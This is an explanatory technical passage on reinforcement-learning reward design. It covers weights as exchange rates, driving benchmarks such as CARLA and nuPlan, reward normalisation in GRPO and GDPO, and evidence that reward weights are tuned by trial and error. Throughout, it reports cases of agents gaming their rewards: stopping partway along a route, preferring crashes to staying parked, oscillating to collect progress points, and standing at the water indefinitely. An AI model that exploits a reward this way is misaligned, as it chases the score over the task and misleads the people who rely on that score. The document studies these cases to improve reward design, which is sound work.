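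CARLA also runs a public leaderboard for driving systems. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the driving score is the percentage of the route completed times an infraction penalty. This penalty was a multiplier that shrank exponentially as infractions accumulated. CARLA reports that entrants scored higher by deliberately stopping partway, since driving on put more of their score at risk than it could add.

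In March 2025 the leaderboard changed to a new rule, set out in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*:

penalty = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ),

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j. The coefficient cⱼ is 1 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign.

The table compares the new rule with an exponential one for a car that hits another vehicle once in each fifth of the route. The exponential rule multiplies the score by 0.6 for each collision, a figure chosen for illustration.

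| Where the car stops | Exponential penalty | New penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| 40% | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 60% | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| 80% | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| 100% | 7.8 | 22.2 |

The car should stop after 40% of the route under the exponential rule, but under the new one it should always continue, as long as infractions come at a steady rate. If they don't, stopping early can still earn a higher score. A car with no infractions after 80% of the route scores 80 if it stops there, but 71 if it finishes and runs one red light on the way.

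The new penalty contains a weighted sum, so infractions trade off at fixed rates. Hitting one pedestrian adds as much to the sum as running four stop signs.

nuPlan, a simulator built on recordings of real traffic, also mixes the two forms. As Jaeger and colleagues describe it, the score is a product of requirements times a weighted average. The requirements are to cause no collision, stay on the road, drive in the right direction and make progress. The average covers time to collision, route completion, speed-limit compliance and comfort, in the ratio 5:5:4:2. Comfort can therefore compensate for slow progress, but nothing can compensate for causing a crash.

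A partly additive reward did better on this benchmark. Jaeger and colleagues trained a second version of CaRL whose reward summed route completion, time to collision, speed and comfort, weighted in nuPlan's own ratios, instead of multiplying them. The score rose from 91.3 to 93.9 when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and from 90.6 to 93.1 when they reacted to the car. This version was the first purely learned system to beat the best rule-based planner in both settings. In the replayed traffic, comfort improved most, from 89 to 97, while the collision score barely changed. The second version also trained on twice as much data, so the new reward may not account for all of the improvement.

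In preliminary tests in CARLA, the same additive reward made driving worse, because the car again learned to stay still. That mistake is harder to learn in nuPlan, because its simulations start with the car moving at the recorded human driver's speed, and a car that stops may be hit by traffic that doesn't react to it.

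## What a weight says when attributes have different units

### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose a designer scores car trips by travel time and comfort, subtracting 1 point for each second and 30 points for each hard stop. The agent will then accept up to 30 extra seconds to avoid one hard stop. In general, if two penalized attributes have weights w₁ and w₂, one unit of the second counts as much as w₂/w₁ units of the first, so only the ratio of the weights matters, as in section 4.

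Some published driving rewards contain strange exchange rates, which follow from the penalties and step lengths that Knox and colleagues list. In the intersection reward of Isele and colleagues (section 1), a collision costs as much as 1,000 steps of waiting, or 200 seconds. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) trained a car to drive through a roundabout. At the speed that earns the most, the car gains 4.9 points every tenth of a second and loses 10 in a collision, which is what it earns by driving one metre. Liang and colleagues (2018) subtract 100 points for hitting a pedestrian and another 100 for every tenth of a second that the car overlaps the sidewalk. (These rates leave out one effect: a collision also ends the trip, so the car stops collecting rewards and penalties.)

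A bad rate can make crashing the better option for an agent. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a car whose route is blocked by a stationary obstacle. A human driver would wait as long as necessary. An agent that loses 1 point per second and 100 points for a collision does better by crashing if the wait would last more than 100 seconds. Abouelazm and colleagues think that adjusting the weights may help but won't fully solve the problem. Their own reward function also penalises getting dangerously close to other road users, and it does not penalise running out of time.

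### Units and ranges

The size of a weight depends on the unit of its attribute. For example, a reward function might give 1 point per metre of progress and −2 points per second on a trip of 1,000 metres that lasts 60 seconds.

| Units | Weight on distance | Weight on time | Score for the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres and seconds | 1 | −2 | 1,000 − 120 = 880 |
| Kilometres and minutes | 1,000 | −120 | 1,000 − 120 = 880 |

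The weight on time is twice the weight on distance in the first row and about an eighth of it in the second. Both rows give every possible trip the same score, so they describe the same preferences. A weight without its unit therefore gives no information about how important an attribute is.

The effect of a weight also depends on how much its attribute differs between the available policies. If every policy completes the 1,000-metre route, distance adds 1,000 points to each and doesn't affect the choice. If their trips last between 60 and 90 seconds, time alone decides which policy is best. For the same reason, whether safety matters more than comfort depends on the amounts of each being compared. Most people would accept a slightly higher chance of a scratched bumper to avoid an hour of carsickness, but not a serious injury to avoid one hard stop.

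### Fines, court time and jail

The legal penalties that Knox and colleagues discuss (section 1) show how hard it can be to find the exchange rate. To add up a fine of $200, three hours in court and a day in jail, we need a dollar value for an hour in court and another for a day in jail. Court time and jail time can both be measured in hours, but they still need an exchange rate, because few people would consider an hour in court equal to an hour in jail.

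The driver's penalties also leave out costs to other people, such as the work of the police and the courts. A designer who adds these costs may count some of them twice, because a separate collision penalty might already include them. Double counting changes the exchange rate without changing any weight. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one attribute penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, so damage to the car counts under both. They suggest removing the repair costs from the collision penalty.

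Passenger experience has no natural unit. Knox and colleagues mention the fear that passengers feel when a driver brakes later than they would like, even if the car is never in danger. A designer could ask passengers for a rating or record whether they use the service again. But a weighted sum of ratings from 1 to 5 assumes that going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 4 to 5, and the scale doesn't guarantee this.

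### Values that may have no exchange rate

Some philosophers think that certain values have no exchange rate, in which case a designer could not find one by looking harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, by Andersson and Hsieh (2025), calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The standard example comes from Joseph Raz, who imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. They don't seem equal either, because then a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong.

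No single-number score can represent this judgment, because if two options have the same score, any improvement to one breaks the tie. Ruth Chang, who has written extensively on such choices, says in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) that "better, worse or equal" may cover every possibility for lengths and weights, but not for values. She adds a fourth relation, being "on a par".

In one example, Chang compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. To show that they are still comparable, Chang imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. She argues that such a small difference can't make two comparable people incomparable. Since Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor,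 he must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

The designer of a linear reward function has to pick an exchange rate between a faster trip and a smoother one, but the need to pick a rate doesn't show that one rate is correct. People's choices don't imply a single rate either, although a common argument is that every choice does, whatever people say about their values. Someone who takes a route that is 90 seconds slower and has three fewer hard stops has shown only that avoiding a hard stop is worth at least 30 seconds to them on that trip. The same person might consider any rate from 20 to 60 seconds reasonable and choose differently tomorrow.

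Other philosophers deny that values are incommensurable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that one option is better or the two are equal, and we just don't know which. John Broome and others think that "better than" is vague, like "bald", and has borderline cases. Critics have found many counterexamples to a principle that Broome's main argument for this relies on.

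A reward designer may not need to settle this dispute, since each view can leave a range of defensible rates. The designer can instead check whether the best policy changes within that range. If one policy scores highest at every rate from 20 to 60 seconds, the designer can choose any of them. If the best policy changes at 40 seconds, the choice of rate affects which policy wins, and the designer should make that choice openly. This approach fits Włodek Rabinowicz's account of value, on which one option is better than another if preferring it is rationally required, and two options are on a par if either preference is rationally permissible.

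An agent can't easily find these cases by itself. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents built on multi-objective optimisation can't identify incommensurability. The Pareto front from section 4, for example, includes some pairs of policies where people would choose instantly and others where they would never settle on a choice, with nothing to show which pairs are which.

### Putting every attribute on the same scale

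Many designers deal with different units by normalising the attributes, which means rescaling them to a similar size. Range normalisation subtracts the lowest possible value and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest, so every attribute runs from 0 to 1. Abouelazm and colleagues do this for each driving objective and argue that it makes the weights more transparent. Their weights then fall by a constant factor from one priority level to the next, but they still used empirical tuning to set the weight on collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal. Their complete reward function reduced collisions by 21% on average compared with baseline rewards at simulated intersections without traffic lights.

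Normalising removes the units, but it also sets an exchange rate between the attributes. Suppose trips last between 600 and 900 seconds and have between 0 and 10 hard stops. With equal weights after range normalisation, 300 seconds count as much as 10 stops, so one stop is worth 30 seconds. If the designer adds a congested route on which trips can last 1,800 seconds, the range of times grows to 1,200 seconds and one stop becomes worth 120 seconds, even though the designer's preferences about comfort haven't changed.

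Dividing instead by an attribute's standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, makes the rate depend on the agent's current behaviour. If a car has a collision on 1% of its trips, the standard deviation of "had a collision" is about 0.1. A weight of 1 on the normalised attribute is then a penalty of about 10 per collision. If the car improves to a collision on 0.01% of trips, the standard deviation falls to about 0.01 and the penalty rises to about 100. The size of the penalty depends on how often the car crashes and not on how bad a crash is, though a rising penalty may be a good thing.

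Normalisation can also move the zero point. Knox notes that adding a constant to every reward is safe if all trajectories have the same length, but not in typical tasks that end at a goal or a failure. For example, a reward of −1 for every step until arrival encourages the car to arrive quickly. Adding 2 to each reward makes it +1 per step, and the car does best if it never arrives. Normalising the total for each trip avoids this because it adds the same constant to every trip, whatever its length.

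Knox also warns about clipping, which limits rewards to a fixed range. In his example, the reward is −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for arriving. If the learning algorithm clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty shrinks to the same size as the reward for arriving.

### Normalising each reward in language-model training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular way to train language models, has normalisation built in. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt. Training then makes each response more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With several rewards, developers usually add them up before normalising. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, points out that the rewards that vary most can then dominate, even if the others have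 substantial weights.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, normalise each reward separately before adding. For two rewards, the advantage is

A = w₁(r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + w₂(r₂ − μ₂)/σ₂

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of each reward within the group. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, which doesn't change their order. The effective weight on each original reward is therefore w/σ.

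The paper's main argument for normalising each reward separately is that normalising their sum loses information. Suppose the model writes two responses, each scored on two yes-or-no rewards, and the first earns neither. If the second earns one reward, GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If it earns both, GRPO gives the same advantages, although the difference in quality is larger. Normalising each reward separately and then adding the results gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the second response earns both.

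Another of Liu and colleagues' examples doesn't work. Three responses earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues state that their method gives non-zero advantages here. This is true for each reward separately, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero.

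Separate normalisation also changes the exchange rate from prompt to prompt. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a mathematics question, and each answer earns one point for being correct and one for staying within a length limit. Eight answers are correct, and all 16 are within the limit except one of the correct ones.

| Answer | Sum of rewards | Advantage after separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|
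| Correct and short enough | 2 | 1.22 |
| Wrong but short enough | 1 | −0.72 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | −2.78 |

The plain sum gives the last two answers the same score. Normalising each reward separately puts the wrong answer well ahead of the other. Nearly all the answers were short enough, so the length reward has a small standard deviation, and dividing by it gives that reward a large effective weight.

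Even so, the method did better than GRPO in most of the comparisons Liu and colleagues report. In a test of software tool use, averaged over five training runs, it raised a small model's accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correctly formatted output from 76.3% to 80.7%. Their mathematics experiments are more informative about weights. The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with equal weights on correctness and length.

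| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only for correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the ordinary length reward, both methods shortened answers but lost some correct ones. The two rewards had equal weights, but this doesn't imply that Liu and colleagues considered the trade fair. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only 0.25 had a clear effect. They explain that a model tends to maximise the easier reward first, almost regardless of the weights. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, a gate like the one in section 5, lowering that reward's weight had a steadier effect.

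Verma, whose search agent appeared in section 5, also tried normalising each reward within the group. This method, Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, is different from NVIDIA's but has the same abbreviation, GDPO. Verma reports that none of its four versions did better than adding the rewards before normalising them, with a gate for correctness.

Verma's explanation is that the rewards are correlated. An agent that searches thoroughly tends to find better answers but also incurs a larger search penalty, so the separately normalised rewards conflict. The same conflict exists in a plain sum, so correlation can't be the whole explanation. Separate normalisation, unlike a plain sum, makes small terms large. Suppose one answer is correct and has a search penalty of 0.02, while the other is wrong and has a penalty of 0.01. Their plain totals are 0.98 and −0.01, but after separate normalisation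 with equal weights both get an advantage of zero. This fits Verma's other diagnosis, that the signal from correct answers became diluted.

The record is messier than the clean negative Verma describes. The first version failed, the second crashed or was unstable, the third ran out of memory at around step 213, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250. The run they were compared with also used Clip-Cov, a technique for keeping the agent exploring, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of normalisation. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses NVIDIA's version to train another agent that answers questions by searching. Verma's failures are a reason to check what normalising does to the smaller terms, but they are not strong evidence against NVIDIA's method.

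### Reading preferences back from a reward

Whatever the units, a designer can check a reward function by comparing the returns of whole trips. Knox and colleagues propose two tests. The first checks whether the returns rank trips in the order people prefer. If everyone agrees that trip B is better than trip A, then G(B) should be higher than G(A).

They applied it to the halfway crash and the parked car from section 1, under nine published rewards. Besides those already mentioned, the nine include rewards from Cai and colleagues (2019) for driving through crowds, Min, Kim and Huh (2019) for motorway driving, and Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2020) and Wang and colleagues (2020) for city driving.

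| Reward function | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Jaritz and colleagues | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Liang and colleagues | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Min and colleagues | 667 | 0 | 1,354 |
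| Toromanoff and colleagues | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Wang and colleagues | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |

The table corrects two rows. Knox and colleagues give −515.71 for the crash under Cai and colleagues' reward, which leaves out the part of the collision penalty that depends on speed. The full penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), or about 2,326 points at the assumed 1.35 metres per second. Knox and colleagues' later results for this reward use the correct figure, so their conclusions stand. The returns for Min and colleagues were also off, by at most 7 points.

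Only the first two rewards rank the crash below staying parked. The other seven rank it above, though one of these, from Jaritz and colleagues, is for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge it by real-world safety standards. The returns also depend on assumptions about speed and distance, but the gaps between them are large. Under Chen's and Wang's rewards, even a car that crashes as soon as it sets off does better than a parked car, because the parked car collects penalties until time runs out. Chen's reward gives −11 for an immediate crash and −50 for staying parked.

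The second test also measures how much risk a reward function accepts. It finds the indifference point from section 3, the probability p for which

G(safe) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = [G(safe) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)].

With 1 for success, −10 for a crash and 0 for staying parked, p is 10/11. The agent will therefore drive as long as it completes more than ten safe trips for every crash. Many people would find that crash rate unacceptable in a taxi service, even though a penalty ten times as large as the reward may look strict to its designer. Designers can also start with a target risk and solve the equation for the penalty, as section 8 explains.

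Knox and colleagues converted each indifference point into the distance driven per collision. There are p/(1 − p) safe trips for each crash, and the crash itself happens halfway through a trip, so

distance per collision = [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × length of the trip.

| Reward function | Indifference point | Safe trips per crash | Length of trip | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isele and colleagues | 0.835 | 5 | 20 m | 0.11 km |
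| Cai and colleagues | 0.962 | 25 | 40 m | 1.02 km |

The other seven rewards have no indifference point, since they favour setting out even if every trip ends in a crash.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. They took the rate of police-reported collisions for that age group, which has the most collisions per kilometre, and multiplied it by 37 to account for drunk driving. All nine rewards permit a higher crash rate than this, and the strictest, from Cai and colleagues, permits one about 2,000 times as high.

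The factor of 2,000 is rough because police reports miss many minor collisions and the simulated trips are very short. With the same indifference point, one-kilometre trips would give about 26 km per collision instead of 1. But the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per collision by the same estimate, so the gap would still be large after either correction.

### Penalties that teach the car not to move

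Making the collision penalty much larger to fix this can teach an untrained car to stay parked, as section 3 explained. If arriving earns 1 point, staying parked earns 0 and a crash costs c, driving is worthwhile only if c is less than p/(1 − p), where p now means the car's current chance of arriving safely. A car that crashes on half its trips will drive only if c is below 1. At one crash in ten trips the limit is 9, and at one in a hundred it is 99. A car that starts with a penalty of 99 and crashes on half its trips is right to stay parked, but then it never gets the practice it needs to improve. Abouelazm and colleagues similarly avoid giving progress the lowest weight because the agent might settle on never moving.

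Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but don't think it justifies a lenient reward function. The reward function defines the task, and the definition of good driving shouldn't depend on how well the car currently drives. They suggest starting training from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually, as section 3 described. The lower penalty would then be temporary reward shaping, which ends when the penalty reaches its true value and the car is learning from the intended reward function. They offer no experiment to support this and list a demonstration as future work.

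## Why weights are tuned by trial and error, and what follows

In trial-and-error reward design, the designer writes a reward function, trains an agent on it, and watches what the agent does. The designer then changes the reward function and trains again, repeating this until the behaviour looks right. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) mentions that researchers sometimes call this "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks.

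Tuning reward functions by trial and error is very common. The eight driving teams from section 1 all told Knox and colleagues that they had started with a linear reward function, then changed its weights or attributes until the agent learned a satisfactory policy. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. According to *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), 89% of those surveyed said that the rewards they had designed were sub-optimal. Both samples are small, but their results agree. Tuning can also take many attempts. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), people tuning eight weights for a simulated lunar lander changed them more than 40 times on average.

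### Four possible causes

**Attributes have no common unit.** Knox and colleagues conjectured this (section 1). It is plausible because exchange rates between units are hard to find (section 6), but it can't be the whole explanation. Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts a task with only one thing to measure, so there was nothing to convert, and 28 still tried several reward functions.

**Designers can't foresee the effect of a reward function.** There is some direct evidence for this cause. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions and asked which one better matched an expert's ranking of behaviour. When the practitioners had only the reward functions and the ranked examples to go on, they picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance.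 One called it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" the result. The sudden switches of policy in section 4 make guessing even harder. But some mistakes can be found without any training, for example by adding up the rewards for a crashed car and a parked car, as in section 6, and seeing which total is higher.

A reward function defines the task, but it also has to help the agent learn. An agent rewarded only for success often succeeds too rarely to learn, so designers add smaller rewards as hints, a practice called reward shaping. Nobody values these hints for their own sake, so no price or preference can determine their weights. The right weights are the ones that make the agent learn well, and the designer has to train the agent to find them.

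This cause has the strongest evidence. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed, and none of the eight they examined in detail separated the hints from the definition of the task. In the experiment by Booth and colleagues, 29 of the 30 experts added hints, although every available algorithm could learn the task without them.

**There is no accepted test of a reward function.** Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure how well a utility function matches the interests of the people it affects. Designers therefore judge a reward function by the agent it produces. This is slow, and it doesn't show whether an agent drives badly because the reward is wrong or because the algorithm failed to learn. Muslimani and colleagues point out that some existing measures compare a reward function with a correct one, which the designer usually doesn't have.

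Their own measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, needs only a person's judgements about which of two outcomes is better. If P pairs are in the same order under the reward function and Q pairs are in the opposite order, and there are no ties, the coefficient is

(P − Q) / (P + Q).

The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Their example uses the returns from section 1: 10 for arriving safely, 0 for staying parked, −50 for crashing, and 4 for a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of a crash. A person who would rather stay parked than take the gamble ranks one of the six pairs differently from the reward function, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

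When participants could see the coefficient, they picked the better reward function 93% of the time instead of 65%. However, the "expert" ranking used to compute it came from the task metric, the designer's separate measure of success, which designers often lack. The coefficient also counts every pair equally. A reward function that ranked staying parked above arriving safely, but got every other pair right, would also score 0.67, even though its agent would stay parked.

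### Hints that leave the task unchanged

In the driving papers, cars earn reward for staying near the centre of the lane, keeping away from other vehicles and not changing lanes. This is usually good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Jaritz and colleagues, whose racing reward appeared in section 1, reported that their cars missed the best line partly because they always tried to return to the centre of the track.

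Real attributes also conflict with one another. A penalty for fuel use discourages accelerating, even to avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues explain that if the weights are right, giving up some fuel economy for safety, or the reverse, makes the trip better overall, whereas giving up safety to collect more points for a hint makes the trip worse.

Knox advises designers to specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. Suppose an agent on a grid gets 1 point for every move towards a goal and 0 for any other move. Its return is the number of moves towards the goal, so it does best by stepping back and forth and never arriving. A reward of −1 per step until arrival avoids this problem because the return is the negative of the time taken.

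There is a safe way to give hints. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a designer can assign every state a number Φ, called its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, without changing which policy is best. Without discounting, the potentials of all the states in between cancel, and the hints over a whole trip add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). If Φ is zero wherever a trip can end, the hints change the return of every trip from the same start by the same amount.

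For example, let the true return be 1 for arriving, −5 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. Let Φ be the share of the route covered so far, and 0 once the trip ends.

| Trip | True return | Hints along the way | Hint at the last step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Crashes halfway | −5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At every step, the car gets a signal that it is going the right way, and the totals don't change. Muslimani and colleagues proved a stronger result for tasks that never end. They showed that hints of this form preserve the ranking of all gambles between trajectories if the gambles share starting conditions.

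The progress term in the original CARLA reward (section 1) is also a change in potential, but the reward never subtracts those points when the trip ends, so the car that crashes halfway keeps its 500 points. If progress were only meant to guide learning, subtracting the points at the end of every trip would fix this.

None of the eight papers with shaping used a recognised safe method. Knox cautions that people often overlook the assumptions behind these methods, and that researchers still disagree about how desirable the methods are.

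### Reward functions that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues tested what happens to a reward function when the learning algorithm changes. Their task, Hungry Thirsty, uses a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps, and on each it can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

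A reward function for this task is a list of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

[hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither].

The task metric itself is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Other lists can add hints, such as a reward for not being thirsty.

Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfit to a learning setting if it produces better results on the task metric than another reward function in that setting, but worse results across a wider range of settings. A learning setting consists of an algorithm, its hyperparameters (adjustable values such as the learning rate) and an environment.

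They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, ten times each, using the Q-learning algorithm with different discount factors and learning rates. They then ranked the reward functions by the task metric and compared the rankings. Neural-network algorithms take much longer to train, so they compared algorithms using 107 expert-written reward functions. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for opposite rankings.

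| Settings compared | Reward functions | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C (algorithms) | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of PPO, A2C, DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

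Without ties, a τ of 0.1 means that 55% of pairs of reward functions rank in the same order in both settings, compared with 50% by chance. Knowing that a reward function works well in one setting is therefore almost no help in predicting how it will do in another.

Two things make the problem look worse in these numbers than it is. Each score is an average of only ten training runs, so even two rankings from the same setting wouldn't match perfectly. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best (section 1), so a reward function may fail at a new discount factor because it now describes a different task, not because the agent has trouble learning. But changing the learning rate doesn't change which policy is best, and τ was just as low in that case.

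The individual cases are more convincing because Booth and colleagues reran them many more times. With the reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents spent about 94,000 training steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8 and about 13,000 when it was 0.99, averaged over 1,000 runs. Another reward function scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the scores were roughly 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still very large, and some shrinkage is expected when the most extreme case is chosen for rerunning.

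This matters for research as well as for products. If someone tunes a reward function with one algorithm and then compares that algorithm with others on the same reward, the comparison is unfair to the others. Similarly, when a study removes one component of an algorithm to see whether that component helps, performance may fall only because the designer tuned the reward with it in place. Knox and colleagues add that designers probably train the final agent for longer than the agents they used for tuning, which is another difference from the setting in which the reward was tuned.

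Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, found a similar but more uneven pattern in a lunar-landing task. For several pairs of a reward weight and a hyperparameter, they tried 100 values of one with 100 values of the other. The best weight on distance from the landing pad depended strongly on the hyperparameters, the best weight on speed less so, and the best weight on tilting hardly at all. In some cases, a small change in a reward weight took the agent from success to failure.

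Weights don't always need careful tuning. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) reports that a fairly wide range of weights worked in simulations of human arm movements. When the reward had no term for muscular effort, changing the weight on distance to the target by a factor of up to 1,000 made hardly any difference. When it did have an effort term, weighting that term too heavily made the agent fail the task. Sensitivity to the weights seems to depend on whether improving one term worsens another.

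### Thirty experts and one small grid

Booth and colleagues also watched people design rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The 30 participants came from four American research universities. Eighteen were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers and the rest were master's students or advanced undergraduates, all with research experience or an in-depth course in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its hyperparameters, and those whose agents finished in the top ten earned a bonus. Participants tried about four reward functions on average.

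The researchers first checked whether each final reward function described the task correctly. They computed its best policy directly, so difficulties with learning played no part, and compared it with the best policy under the task metric. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the reward functions passed, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the experts submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task in at least one layout, even though the task metric itself would have been a valid reward function.

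They then looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easier layout. Fifteen of them (68%) had rejected a reward function that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant tried a reward function that scored 138,092 with DDQN, then submitted one that scored 1,031.

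The 68% figure is less reliable than the 53% figure. The threshold for "clearly better" was 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, an average of four steps per 200-step episode, and a reward function had to fall short with just one of the three algorithms to count. The test also did not account for the algorithm the participant had chosen. It therefore shows that a final choice did worse elsewhere, but not that it did better in the participant's own setting, which the definition of overfitting requires.

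Both results come from a single task, chosen because it has a known metric. Designers of driving rewards have no such metric, so their problem is probably harder.

### Scoring each state instead of the total

Most of the invalid reward functions came from ranking the four conditions from best to worst and giving each a number to match, which 83% of the experts described doing in the recordings. One expert reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and thirst was worse than hunger, and submitted [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1].

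This reward function ranks individual moments reasonably, but the policy that maximises total reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. Suppose the food is nine steps away. Even if the agent is lucky and doesn't become thirsty on the way, a round trip earns 0.3 on each of the nine steps there, about 1 on each of the ten or so steps it can eat before thirst sets in, and −1 on each of the nine steps back. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. An agent that stays at the water is thirsty at most a tenth of the time, so it averages at least 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step.

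Roach's driving reward, which taught some cars to wait at green lights (section 5), had the same fault.

Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate, and knowing this didn't always prevent mistakes. One participant explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, then submitted a reward function that gives 0.5 for that condition. Under this function, the agent's best policy is to stay hungry when the food and water are in opposite corners.

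Knox asks in his slides whether the word "reward" is part of the problem. In everyday use it means praise for a good act, and earlier work by Knox and Stone found that people without technical training also give learning agents feedback in this short-sighted way. A practical remedy is to choose rewards whose total has a plain meaning, such as the time taken or the probability of winning.

### When tuning is legitimate

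Trial and error does catch mistakes. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers' reward functions, and they suspect designers would have noticed and removed any during tuning. The changes are not always guesses, since half of the experts in the grid study named a specific error at least once before changing their reward function.

Knox and colleagues accept tuning in two situations. A designer may tune a shaping reward that is separate from the reward defining the task, because the shaping reward is part of the method of solving the problem, like a learning rate. A designer may also change the task reward after the agent's behaviour has changed the designer's view of what good performance is. For example, someone might watch a car that always brakes safely but late, realise that passengers would find this frightening, and add a term for it. Knox and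 colleagues object to changing the definition of the task because a particular algorithm has trouble with it.

A designer can describe almost any change to the reward as a new understanding of the task, so it helps to ask whether the change would still make sense if a different algorithm had produced the same trip. A penalty for late braking passes this check, because late braking frightens passengers however the car learned it. A larger reward for progress, added because the car wasn't moving, fails unless progress is worth more than the designer first thought.

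Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a hyperparameter that helps the algorithm learn. Knox suggests plotting both returns during training. If the return with hints keeps rising while the true return falls, the agent is collecting hints and getting worse at the task. Separate rewards also let the designer use a different discount factor for each.

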